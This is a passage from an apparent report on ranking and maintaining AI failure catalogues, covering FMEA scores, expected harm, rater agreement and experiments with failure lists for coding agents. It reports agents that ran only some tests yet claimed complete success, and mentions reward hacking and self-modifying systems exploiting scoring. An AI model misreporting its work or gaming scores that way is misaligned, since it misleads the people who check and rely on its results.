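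Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, calculated the 1.4 per cent by dividing the number of flaws first found to be exploited in the first half of 2026 by the number published in the same period. Some of the exploited flaws were years old, so the ratio is not exactly the share of new flaws that attackers use. It has fallen from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023 because publications grew much faster than attacks. The share is similar for flaws published in a single year. VulnCheck (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 attackers had exploited 1 per cent of the flaws published that year, though they may still exploit others.

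A catalogue of machine learning failures has dozens of entries, but its readers have little data for ranking them. Incident counts seldom come with a record of how much the systems were used, so most teams have to estimate how likely each failure is.

### Multiplying three scores

In traditional FMEA, a team gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues (2026), in *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model*, explain what each one measures. Severity (*S*) is the harm done by the final effect on the user or system. Occurrence (*O*) is the likelihood of the failure mode. Detection (*D*) is the team's ability to notice the failure in time to prevent the final effect, and its scale runs backwards, so 10 means the failure is hardest to notice. The product is the *risk priority number* (RPN):

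RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

The RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team works on the failures with the highest numbers first. The team then scores each failure again to estimate the effect of a repair. A repair usually lowers the occurrence or detection score but not the severity score, because the team scores severity as if the failure had already happened.

Suppose the factory in the earlier example scores two failures of its maintenance assistant. The first is giving the wrong pressure for a valve, which could kill a technician. This is rare and the technician would usually notice, so the team scores it 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. The second is giving the wrong part number, which wastes a trip to the storeroom. The team scores this 3 × 6 × 5 = 90, so it deals with the wrong part number before the wrong pressure.

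The multiplication goes wrong because the scores are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could relabel its top severity class 30 instead of 10 without changing the order of the classes. The valve failure would then score 120 and come first, although neither the assistant nor the factory had changed.

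The steps on each scale are also uneven. In older manuals from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, an occurrence score of 10 covered any failure with a probability of 50 per cent or more, according to Quality Digest (2020). Suppose a scale keeps that definition of 10 and defines 9 as 1 in 3, 3 as 1 in 15,000 and 2 as 1 in 150,000. Moving from 2 to 3 makes a failure ten times as likely but raises the RPN by only half, while moving from 9 to 10 makes it one and a half times as likely and raises the RPN by 11 per cent. In machine learning systems with millions of users, most of the important failures are at the rare end of such a scale, where the RPN most understates differences in likelihood.

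Failures with the same RPN can also be very different. Quality Digest compares a defect that scores 10 × 8 × 3 with one that scores 3 × 8 × 10. Both have an RPN of 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance that inspectors seldom catch. The older method partly remedied this by requiring attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

Engineers have long known about these problems. AIAG (2008) suggested in its manual that teams not use the RPN as their main measure of risk, but Schmitt and colleagues described ranking by RPN in their 2025 method for machine learning.

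Better instructions alone may not fix the scores. Perreault and colleagues describe a 1991 review of FMEAs from nine suppliers. All of the FMEAs had at least some of seven deficiencies, including "reckless and improper severity classification", even though the suppliers' contracts included a military standard that addressed all seven. Perreault and colleagues think timing is part of the problem. Teams are supposed to do an FMEA early, while the design is easy to change, but they need details and test data that arrive later, so the early scores are partly guesses.

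### Action Priority

In 2019 AIAG and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with tables of *Action Priority* (AIAG, 2019). The team still gives three scores from 1 to 10, but instead of multiplying them, it looks up the combination in a table, which gives a priority of high, medium or low. A high priority means the team must find an action or justify having none, a medium one means it should, and a low one means it may. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another widely used FMEA standard, also adopted the method.

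The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. It therefore assigns different priorities to the two defects that tied at 240, high for the one that can kill a customer and medium for the annoyance.

The table is less useful for the factory, where it gives both the valve failure (10, 2, 2) and the wrong part number (3, 6, 5) a low priority. The wasted trip no longer ranks above the possible death, but the team may decide to do nothing about either. The handbook recommends that managers review failures with a severity of 9 or 10 only if their priority is high or medium, so they wouldn't review the valve failure either. The old rule about severities of 9 and 10 was cruder, but it would have caught the valve failure.

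This may be acceptable in car manufacturing, where engineers often have years of data to support an occurrence score of 2. A team with a new language model may have only a few hundred tests. If the valve failure's occurrence score should have been 4, its priority would be high.

Quality Digest considers the new method's qualitative approach an advantage. This approach avoids false arithmetic, but a team using it cannot tell how much worse one high-priority failure is than another, or whether a repair is worth its cost.

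### Estimating expected harm

Multiplication is legitimate when the numbers measure real quantities. Pan and colleagues' estimate of risk, mentioned earlier, is

*R* ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

P(violation) is the probability of the failure per use, and E[severity | violation] is the average harm when it happens. Suppose the bank wants to compare two failures of its fraud detector, which handles a million payments a day:

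| | Honest payment blocked | Account takeover missed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per payment | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average cost of each failure | £2 | £5,000 |
| Expected cost per payment | £0.01 | £0.05 |
| Expected cost per day | £10,000 | £50,000 |

Blocked payments are 500 times as common, but missed takeovers cost the bank five times as much. An FMEA team, multiplying severity, occurrence and detection, might well have given both a score of 80, with 2 × 8 × 5 for the blocked payments and 8 × 2 × 5 for the takeovers.

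The formula has no separate term for detection because noticing a failure matters only if it reduces the harm. If reviewers recovered the money in half of the missed takeovers, the average cost would fall to £2,500 and the expected cost would halve. If they noticed the takeovers too late to recover any money, neither cost would change.

The estimate needs a common unit of harm, which is easy to find for a bank's losses and difficult for most other harms. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy infringement, but Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, does not claim that a given level means the same amount of harm in each. A team that averaged those levels, or multiplied them by a probability, would repeat the mistake of the RPN. It could instead calculate the expected harm separately for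 each kind, such as pounds lost and people injured, and leave the comparison to somebody with the authority to make it.

### When the average depends on rare disasters

Pan and colleagues warn that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, which makes the average hard to estimate even when everything is in pounds. The Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, shows why. If every loss is at least £100, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

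P(loss > *x*) = (100 / *x*)^α

The exponent α controls how quickly large losses become rare. The average loss is 100 × α/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

With α = 2, the median loss is £141 and the average is £200. With α = 1.1, the median is £188 and the average is £1,100. The averages differ more than fivefold, but typical losses are similar enough that a team with a few dozen incidents would struggle to tell which case it was in. An expected-harm figure based on those incidents could be badly wrong, most likely too low, because the sample would probably contain none of the largest losses.

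Limiting the worst-case loss makes the ranking much less sensitive to the unknown exponent. If the bank caps each loss at £10,000, the averages become about £199 and £469, and the average loss in the dangerous case falls by more than half. For an agent, a spending limit or a ban on irreversible actions would have a similar effect. Where no such limit exists, the team should record the worst credible loss next to the average.

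### Attackers and the occurrence score

An occurrence score describes how often a failure happens under stable conditions. An attacker can make a rare input common over a weekend, as in the earlier example of the bank's blind spot. Once someone publishes an attack method, an accurate score may become useless within a day.

Security data show how quickly this can happen. Garrity reports that the median time between a vulnerability's publication and evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Cornelißen cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that 88 per cent of attacks with a public demonstration of the method began within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat analysts think attackers may be using language models to compare software before and after a patch, which helps them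 attack anyone who has not installed it.

But not every possible attack should get a high score. Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, although far more were published. Flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery were no more dangerous than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the overall ratio.

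For attacks, a team can replace the occurrence score with facts it can check and date. These include whether an attacker can reach the system, whether anyone has carried out the attack, whether it can be automated, and what the attacker would gain. If any of these facts changes, the team has reason to rank the failure again.

### A rank belongs to a deployment

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ranks vulnerabilities in much this way. In June 2026 it ordered federal agencies to set repair deadlines according to whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them (CISA, 2026). In the worst cases an agency has three days to repair the flaw and must check whether somebody has already broken in. It can defer repairs to less risky flaws.

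CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* uses a decision table to set response deadlines, with no numerical score. An attack has "total" impact, for example, if it gives the attacker complete control of the software or reveals all the information on the system. Two people who disagree about a deadline can see which question they answered differently, which is much harder with a risk priority number (RPN) of 240.

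Three of the four answers concern the flaw and are the same for everyone who runs the software. The fourth, exposure, depends on where an agency has installed the software, so the same flaw can be urgent on a public web server and less urgent on an isolated machine.

The severity and frequency of machine learning failures depend even more on the deployment. An assistant that presents a superseded document as current could cause an injury in a factory, but only a missed lunch in an office canteen. At the factory's current exposure, the assistant's test result implied fewer than one outdated answer a month. Workers at a factory that constantly revised its procedures might ask the same assistant 3,000 questions a month about changed steps and get 20 outdated answers.

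Pan and colleagues similarly argue that a reported incident rate depends on the specific version of the measurement, including its tasks and judges, as well as on the model. A published catalogue can therefore describe possible effects and the evidence for them, but a universal ranking would mislead many readers. Microsoft's severity ratings for types of vulnerability, for instance, are best treated as a starting point.

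### Do raters agree?

Any ranking that uses judgement depends on whether different people would judge the same way. Multiplying the scores magnifies small differences. If one engineer scores a failure 7 × 4 × 5 and another scores it one point higher on each scale, their RPNs are 140 and 240.

A common measure of agreement on ordered categories is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²

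*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of cases that one rater puts in category *i* and the other in category *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ makes large disagreements count for more, so one case rated 1 and 4 counts as much as nine rated 2 and 3. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

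The MIT AI Risk Repository's pilot study of June 2026 used kappa to measure agreement between two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research. The reviewers independently read reports of ten incidents, following the same instructions and using no outside information. For each incident, they rated the severity of ten kinds of harm and assigned one of the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. Kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level, which count as "fair" and "moderate" agreement on a conventional scale.

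Ten incidents are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. The severity figure uses 100 ratings, but there are ten for each incident, so they carry less information than ratings of 100 separate incidents would. The risk-level figure uses only ten ratings, and changing one of them can change kappa a lot. Suppose two raters use a four-point scale, agree on six incidents and differ by one point on the other four. Kappa might be 0.81. If one rater then changes a single rating from 1 to 4, kappa falls to 0.38. The pilot therefore cannot show that experts agree more about legal risk levels than about harm.

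The sample was also not random, because the researchers chose one incident from each of seven kinds of risk and three more from the most common kinds. Both reviewers were judging reported harm, whereas an FMEA team has to imagine the harm from a failure that may never have happened. That is probably harder, though the team knows its own system better than a reader of news reports does.

Clearer definitions may improve agreement on risk levels. Four of the eight language models in the pilot agreed with the experts' final risk levels less often than chance would predict. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts at least as well as the two experts agreed with each other. But Opus 4.6 had proposed those clarifications based on the models' reasoning about the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents.

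Mylius's spot checks of an earlier version of the tracker also support this. About 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and these differences were more common for harms described in words than for quantified harms. It seems easier to agree on whether a loss exceeded £10,000 than on whether it was "major".

### A ranking that a team can defend

Given this much disagreement, a team would find it hard to justify ten levels of severity. Three or four classes are easier to defend, especially if each has a measurable boundary and an example from the team's own work. The factory might use these:

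| Class | Boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent injury | A technician opens a valve that is still under pressure |
| Serious | An injury that needs treatment, or a production line stopped for over a day | A wrongly fitted guard cuts a technician's hand |
| Moderate | A repeated repair, or a line stopped for up to a day | A technician fits a seal by the old procedure and has to replace it |
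| Minor | Wasted time only | A technician fetches the wrong part |

Coarse classes can still make a practical difference. The curl project, which maintains widely used data transfer software, received more security reports than its volunteers could easily handle. Cornelißen reports that since October 2026 the project has dealt privately only with flaws of high or critical severity, and asks people to report the rest in public, where others can help. Over 90 per cent of reports in recent years fell below high severity.

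The catastrophic class needs a minimum requirement, like the old rule for severities of 9 and 10. However rare a failure in this class is estimated to be, somebody with the authority to withdraw the system should decide whether to accept the risk and write down why. Otherwise, people could overlook a possibly fatal failure because of a low occurrence score, which may be a guess.

A floor doesn't help rank failures if too many of them qualify for it, and it is possible to imagine how almost any wrong answer could lead to a death. The team should therefore have to describe each step from the failure to the harm in its own deployment, including why the existing controls might not prevent that harm.

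Teams should record uncertainty separately from the estimate. A team that does not know how often a failure happens may score it 5 out of 10, the same score it would give a failure it had measured and found to be moderately common. The unmeasured failure may need a test before it needs a repair. Giving a range with its source, such as "2 failures in 300 tests, so probably below 2.1 per cent", distinguishes the two cases.

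Suppose 10 of the factory's 100 monthly answers about changed procedures concern pressurised equipment. The test result implies one outdated answer about such equipment roughly every 15 months, or every 5 months at the upper limit. Either rate is high enough for the supervisor to require a second person to check these repairs immediately.

The other 90 answers lead at worst to a repeated repair, which costs perhaps £300. The expected cost is about £180 a month, but could be as high as £570. Wrong part numbers, which the factory has measured more precisely, cost it about £400 a month. The team cannot tell from this evidence which failure is worse, so it could reasonably begin with whichever is cheaper to fix.

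## Do catalogues help practitioners?

A catalogue could help in four ways. Engineers may find its entries relevant, different people may apply them consistently, people may find more failures when they use the catalogue, and their systems may fail less as a result. A bank or factory mostly cares about its systems failing less, but researchers have mostly studied the other three, which are easier to measure. Success in one does not guarantee success in the next, because an engineer can recognise every entry and still overlook a failure, and a team can find a failure and never fix it.

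### Do practitioners find catalogues relevant?

When asked, practitioners usually say that catalogues help, as most did in the survey by Shah and colleagues about faults in agents. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) studied whether practitioners would want to use the methods behind such catalogues. They interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) with the example of a new surgical technique. In STPA, a team starts from the losses it wants to avoid, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and then looks for control actions that would be unsafe if omitted, done wrongly or done at the wrong time.

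The interviewees strongly agreed that both methods would add useful structure to their work. They could easily name failure modes, such as a chatbot that responds unfavourably to people from poorer postcodes, but doubted they could name them all. They also thought FMEA paid too little attention to the setting in which people use a system, and questioned how either method would work for a language model with no defined application. A factory can avoid this problem by analysing its own assistant, but the developer of the underlying model can't analyse every customer's application.

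Many of the obstacles interviewees described came from their organizations more than from the methods. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, some ethics reviews were optional, and the people who assessed a component often had no power to change it. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Interviewees wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it.

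The interviewees gave first impressions, after about five minutes of introduction and during another ten of discussion for each method. Only two of the 30 were engineers. Rismani and colleagues called for studies of whether the methods work.

Experience from real projects is more informative. In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) describe how they changed the ML FMEA worksheet as people applied it. They added a "Step Zero", in which a team defines the problem and analyses hazards to the whole system, and a step for constructing the correct answers or reward signals used in training. They also rewrote the scoring criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones were ambiguous when applied to machine learning. They illustrate the new steps with self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots, and match the worksheet to the requirements of several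 safety standards.

This shows that practitioners found the worksheet relevant enough to use and improve. It also shows a serious gap in the original eleven steps, since a badly constructed reward is a main cause of reward hacking. The paper's abstract calls the method "proven", but its four listed contributions don't include a comparison of failures with and without the worksheet. They are the new steps, the scoring criteria, the match with standards, and perspectives from several industries.

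### Do people apply catalogues consistently?

The evidence on whether people classify failures consistently is mixed. El Emam and Wieczorek found that classifications of code defects were fairly repeatable, but the two experts in the MIT AI Risk Repository's pilot agreed only modestly about the severity of incidents.

One recent system requires a catalogue to pass a consistency test before anyone uses it. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, describe AdaMAST, a program that writes a catalogue for a particular agent system from that system's own logs. The main user of the catalogue is software, often the agent itself. The process has five steps:

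1. A language model reads a sample of logs and identifies the type of work, the agents' roles and signs of trouble, such as loops and tool errors.
2. It proposes named failure codes in three groups, according to whether the repair belongs in the software around the agents, in an agent's role or in the agents' knowledge of the task. In one code from a mathematics system, "premature reasoning truncation", the agent stops partway through a calculation and gives an intermediate figure as its answer.
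3. It merges duplicates and removes codes that the logs do not support. Across 203 catalogues, the median number of codes fell from 24 to 20.
4. Four language models label up to five batches of five new logs. The program accepts the catalogue once their average agreement (kappa) reaches 0.75 and the codes cover enough of the failures. After an unsuccessful batch, it merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again.
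5. The agent receives the accepted list and checks its recent work against it at set points in a task.

The agreement threshold applies to broad areas of failure, not to individual codes. The four models also discuss their labels and build a shared set of rules and examples as they work, so a high score does not show that a newcomer with only the written definitions would choose the same codes. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that the models could agree on the wrong codes.

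Four software experts marked the failures in 117 logs using 20 handwritten categories. A panel of language models then labelled the same logs twice, once with those categories and once with 29 codes from AdaMAST. The panel's agreement with the experts about broad areas, such as reasoning or planning, was 0.52 with the handwritten categories and 0.68 with the AdaMAST codes. Agreement on the 20 specific categories was only about 0.34. Labels like these may be good enough to show that an agent's failures mostly concern planning, but a team should be wary of using them to count one particular failure mode.

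### Do people find more failures?

An early experiment found a large benefit. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that judged whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Models of this type scored above 90 per cent on the standard benchmark, but could treat "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" as the same question.

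All the participants were told to explore different capabilities of the model. Six had no further help. Another six received CheckList's short descriptions of ten capabilities, such as handling negation, typing errors and the order of events. The last six received the same descriptions and software for generating many test sentences from a template. CheckList describes what a language model should be able to do, so it is not quite a failure-mode catalogue, but each capability suggests ways the model could fail.

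| Average per person | No list | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list, which added 3.3 bugs per person, while the templates added 0.7. About 54 per cent of the tests written by people with the list found a bug worth fixing, compared with 38 per cent for people without it, so the gain did not come simply from writing more tests. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but someone else who rated them separately reached nearly identical totals.

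The groups were small. The researchers had designed the list themselves and had found in their own tests that such models failed on many of the listed capabilities. Testers might therefore find fewer bugs with a catalogue written before anyone knows a model's weaknesses. The models are now obsolete, so the result is better evidence about how people test than about what today's models get wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial model that classified text as positive or negative. The team had already tested it extensively, and customers had been reporting bugs for years. Using CheckList, the team thought of about 30 tests, implemented about 20 with the researchers' help, and found many bugs it had not known about. The study had no comparison group, so some of the benefit may have come from spending five hours looking for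 bugs with outside experts. The team planned to fix the bugs in the next version, but the study ended before it could show whether the model failed less.

A larger experiment on ordinary software found no clear benefit from a checklist. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 developers to review a code change that contained security vulnerabilities. One group received no special instructions, and a second was told to look for security problems. The third and fourth groups received the same instruction and a security checklist, and the fourth group's checklist contained only items relevant to the code. The instruction alone made developers eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement.

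The experiments may have had different results because the tasks differed. Reviewers in the second experiment had the faulty code on the screen and perhaps only needed a reason to look for security problems. Testers in the first had to imagine inputs that would make a model fail, and a list is a good source of ideas. If so, a catalogue should help more in planning tests than in inspecting something already on the screen. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. Braz and colleagues also report that some earlier studies of checklists in software inspection found a benefit, while others found no significant difference.

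### Do systems fail less?

There is little evidence on whether catalogues help when people use them. Braz and colleagues cite Smarjov's study of OWASP's security checklist and vulnerabilities reported through HackerOne, where outsiders report flaws to companies. Outsiders were roughly three times as likely to find a new vulnerability if developers had not followed the checklist. However, companies that follow checklists may also hire better developers or test more, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference.

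Controlled experiments are easier to run with agents, because researchers can give the same tasks to the same model and change only the list. Cemri and colleagues tested two agent systems, SWE-agent running GPT-5 and Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, on 50 tasks in which an agent repairs a real software project. Some agents checked their work against MAST, the fixed list of 14 failure modes in multi-agent systems, and others used a list that AdaMAST had derived for their own system. SWE-agent attempted each task once under each condition, and Claude Code three times.

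| Feedback given to the agent | SWE-agent, tasks solved out of 50 | Claude Code, successes in 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 (50%) | 96 (64.0%) |
| Free-text reflection | 30 (60%) | Not tested |
| Fixed list (MAST) | 34 (68%) | 101 (67.3%) |
| Derived list (AdaMAST) | 35 (70%) | 106 (70.7%) |

SWE-agent solved ten more tasks with the derived list than with no feedback, five more than with free-text reflection, and only one more than with the fixed list. Chance could explain the smaller differences. Even if the agent solved five tasks with the derived list that it missed with free-text reflection, and lost none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The gain of ten is more convincing, but free-text reflection alone produced half of it.

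Claude Code succeeded ten more times with the derived list than with no feedback, but this total counts repeated attempts at the same 50 tasks. The gain was five tasks in one run, four in another and one in the third. Cemri and colleagues suggest that the list made the agent reliable on tasks it had previously solved only occasionally, but their figures give this limited support. The agent solved 28 tasks in all three runs with the list and 27 without it. That difference accounts for three of the ten extra successes, and the other seven came from tasks the agent still failed at least once.

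The Claude Code comparison also cannot separate the effect of the list from the effect of pausing to check. A further experiment tested the list separately, using 133 questions that required calculations from documents. The agent had to stop, reflect and repair its work in both conditions, but it had a derived list in only one. It answered 69 questions exactly with the list and 59 without it, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.10). When answers within 5 per cent of the correct figure also counted, the gap shrank to one question. The list may therefore have helped the agent more with the details than with the overall method.

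An agent that solves more tasks does not necessarily make fewer mistakes. For one of the Claude Code runs, a language model reviewed the agent's work without being told which list the agent had used. It found 51 failures without a list, 36 with MAST and 48 with the derived list. The most common failure was running only some of the tests and reporting complete success. This occurred 21 times without a list, 17 times with MAST and 23 times with the derived list, even though the derived list included it. In the SWE-agent experiment, the derived list reduced failures caused mainly by untidy code changes from 13 to none, but those caused mainly by superficial testing rose from 12 to 14. Naming a failure may be enough when the repair is simple, but superficial testing probably needs a stronger control, such as software that runs every test.

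*FAMA* (2026) gives some further support for structured feedback. It describes a system that classifies an agent's errors and chooses a remedy for each kind. On a benchmark of tasks that require tools, the system consistently worked better than asking the agent to review and revise its own answers. The two methods differ in both diagnosis and remedy, so the comparison does not show how much the list of errors contributed.

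### A fixed list or one for each system?

A fixed list such as MAST is ready to use and lets teams compare their results. Cemri and colleagues, several of whom also created MAST, argue that such a list cannot anticipate everything that goes wrong in a particular system. A general list is unlikely to include a programming agent that chooses a fast but unsuitable algorithm, or a science agent whose calculation is consistent but violates a law of physics.

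Their main evidence is that lists derived for different kinds of work had little in common. They measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of entries two lists share by the number of different entries in the lists combined:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The lists of failure modes that a program produced for six domains, including competitive programming, mathematics and a simulated marketplace, had an average overlap of 0.14. Two lists of 20 have that overlap if they share 5 entries, because they then contain 35 different entries and 5/35 is 0.14. Cemri and colleagues reason that if one universal list were sufficient, the program would keep producing it.

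The low figure does not quite establish this, because overlap also depends on each list's wording and level of detail. If one list has an entry for "bad tool call" and another has separate entries for the wrong tool, a missing argument and an invented argument, the two may share no entries while describing the same failures. Differences in length also reduce the overlap, and the final lists ranged from 13 to 44 codes. Even if the shorter list in each pair had been contained in the longer one, the average overlap would have been only about 0.64.

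The program also produces different lists for the same kind of work. When the researchers ran it on samples of 5 to 40 logs from one set of mathematics problems, the lists had between 13 and 21 codes. Deriving two lists from separate logs of the same system would be a useful check. If the two overlapped by only 0.3, for example, much of the difference between domains would come from the way the program writes lists.

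When Cemri and colleagues grouped the codes into broad families, such as looping or using the wrong format, the average overlap rose to 0.50, equivalent to two lists of 20 sharing about 13 entries. The Jaccard index also gives rare and common failures equal weight. In the runs they examined, the most common fifth of the codes accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the recorded failures, so a universal list could cover most failures if it contained the common codes.

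The performance of MAST, the fixed list, is probably the best argument against needing a separate list for every system. MAST came within one task of the derived list on SWE-agent. It produced half of the derived list's gain on Claude Code, even though it was developed for teams of agents and Claude Code worked as a single agent. In another test, the researchers used failure codes to choose the best of five attempts at each of 89 computing tasks. A list derived from olympiad mathematics beat the matching list by one task for two of the three agents and tied with it for the third. The selection software relied heavily on general features of the logs, but the result suggests that a specific list is not always worth deriving.

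A derived list did have a larger advantage when the researchers used failure reports to redesign an agent system. On 655 olympiad problems, the best design found with the derived list solved 602, compared with 586 for MAST and 576 for free-text reflection. Each figure comes from a single search for a better design, so another search might give a different gap. Still, a specific list seems more likely to help someone changing the system, because they need to know which part to change.

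Teams can also combine the two approaches. *BenchTrace* (2026) uses three general classes of failure for every task and defines specific failure modes within them for each task, such as repeatedly moving between the same two places or ignoring an explicit warning. A company could start with a fixed list, which takes almost no effort to try, and add its own entries for failures that the list describes too vaguely for anyone to fix.

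### Does a catalogue become a box-ticking exercise?

Engineers may work through a catalogue to show that they have done so, and stop thinking about failures it does not mention. A passed test can then give false reassurance. Ribeiro and colleagues found that commercial models correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. A hurried team might have recorded fairness as checked, but the researchers pointed out that the models had only shown they were not unfair enough to fail these simple tests.

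Cemri and colleagues asked language models to judge whether agents' logged attempts at tasks had succeeded. Giving the models a list of failure codes sometimes helped. But making them check each code before judging attempts at mathematics problems lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successful and failed attempts) by 0.13 to 0.24. The models found real mistakes and concluded that the attempt had failed, even when the agent had recovered and reached the right answer. A human auditor who has to complete every item on a checklist might make the same error.

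The evidence that lists narrow people's attention is weaker. In the CheckList experiment, people without a list focused on a few familiar capabilities, while people with the list tested more than twice as many. This comparison favours the list somewhat, because the researchers counted capabilities using the list's categories. But people with the list also thought of tests that the researchers had not, and the Microsoft team proposed new capabilities, such as handling long paragraphs as well as single sentences. The list seems to have given them a starting point without stopping them from adding to it.

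How a team uses a catalogue probably matters as much as what is in it. The team could list the failures they expect before opening it, so that it adds to their ideas instead of replacing them, and leave part of each testing session for failures outside the catalogue. They could also require a test result for each completed entry. The developers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues only had to answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" to each item, which takes little effort and leaves no evidence that anyone checked.

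A team can test whether the catalogue narrows engineers' attention by planting two faults in a copy of the factory's assistant, one listed in the catalogue and one not. Some engineers then test the copy with the catalogue and others without it. If those with the catalogue find the listed fault more often but the unlisted one less often, the catalogue is narrowing their attention, and the team can judge whether finding more listed faults is worth missing more unlisted ones.

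## How is a catalogue kept current?

A catalogue entry goes out of date when somebody changes the system, repairs the failure or discovers a new cause for it. Reliability engineers deal with this through a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), in which they diagnose each failure, repair it and check the repair. Pan and colleagues recommend FRACAS for AI systems, where a repair may mean retraining a model, revising a policy or narrowing an agent's permissions.

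### One failure through the loop

Suppose the factory's maintenance assistant tells a technician to tighten a pump coupling to 40 newton metres, but the plate on the pump lists 55.

1. *Record the event.* The technician reports both numbers. The log supplies the assistant's version and the document it retrieved.
2. *Classify it.* The document controller finds the figure of 40 only in a replaced procedure, so the failure belongs under FM-0142, the entry for superseded documents.
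3. *Find the cause.* The procedure received a new number when engineers revised it. Nobody marked the old number as replaced, so the register listed both as current.
4. *Change the system.* The controller corrects the register, looks for other renumbered procedures and changes the approval form, so that nobody can approve a procedure without stating which one it replaces.
5. *Test the change.* The assistant's engineer asks the technician's question again several times, repeats the two questions that failed in the last test, and runs the full test on 300 other procedures.
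6. *Watch for recurrence.* The usual signal is a mismatch between the answer log and the register, which can't reveal a mistake in the register itself. A supervisor therefore compares 20 answers a month with the machines.
7. *Revise the entry.* The controller adds renumbering to the causes, puts some renumbered procedures in the test and notes the weakness in the signal.

In step 5, repeating the questions that failed is a better check on this fault than the full test, which would not be enough on its own. The assistant gave 2 outdated answers to 300 questions last time. Even if the repair had changed nothing, the assistant would still have about a 13 per cent chance of giving none on a fresh set of 300.

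If an engineer skipped step 7 because the assistant was already working again, the next engineer to find that the log matches the register would assume that the document is current.

Some systems can also modify themselves. Pan and colleagues propose treating each change that such a system makes and keeps as a repair, with its own version number, an independent test and a comparison of failures before and after. A person would have to confirm any change with serious consequences. Without these checks, a higher task score could hide the loss of an earlier ability or a new way of exploiting the scoring.

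### When to recheck, merge, split or retire an entry

Most rechecks should follow a change, since earlier test results may no longer apply:

| What changed | What could go wrong | What to recheck first |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new model follows instructions or expresses doubt differently | Fabricated answers, calibration, prompt injection |
| Prompt | A sentence added for one purpose alters other answers | Entries whose controls depend on the prompt |
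| Tool or permission | An agent can take new actions, or a tool returns data in a new form | Tool misuse, false success, unauthorised actions |
| Data source | New documents or records are outdated, wrong or hostile | Superseded documents, distribution shift, poisoned data |
| Users or setting | People ask different questions, and mistakes cost more | Distribution shift and all severity ratings |
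| Outside evidence | Another organisation reports an incident or a new attack | The matching entry, even if nothing local has changed |

Software can start many of these rechecks if each entry lists its triggers, but it can't respond to a change that nobody announces, such as when a supplier updates a model it hosts. A team could catch some of these changes by asking the model a few fixed questions with known answers every day. Each entry should also have a date by which somebody will recheck it even without a trigger.

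If two entries turn out to share the same signals, tests, controls and owners, the team should merge them. The old identifiers should point to the merged entry, so that past incident reports still count towards it. Software can suggest merges, as AdaMAST does when it removes duplicate codes, but somebody who knows the system should check that a merge doesn't hide a rare and dangerous variant.

A team can retire an entry when the conditions for the failure no longer exist, for instance if the factory stops using the assistant. A year without incidents is a poor reason to retire one, because a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses has about a 30 per cent chance of not appearing in a year with 1,200 uses. A control may also be the only thing preventing the failure. The retired entry should keep its identifier and the reason for its retirement, in case the conditions return. Published catalogues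 change more slowly than a team's own. Microsoft took 14 months to revise its list for agents, so a team can't rely on them to include new failures promptly.

### How to tell whether a repair worked

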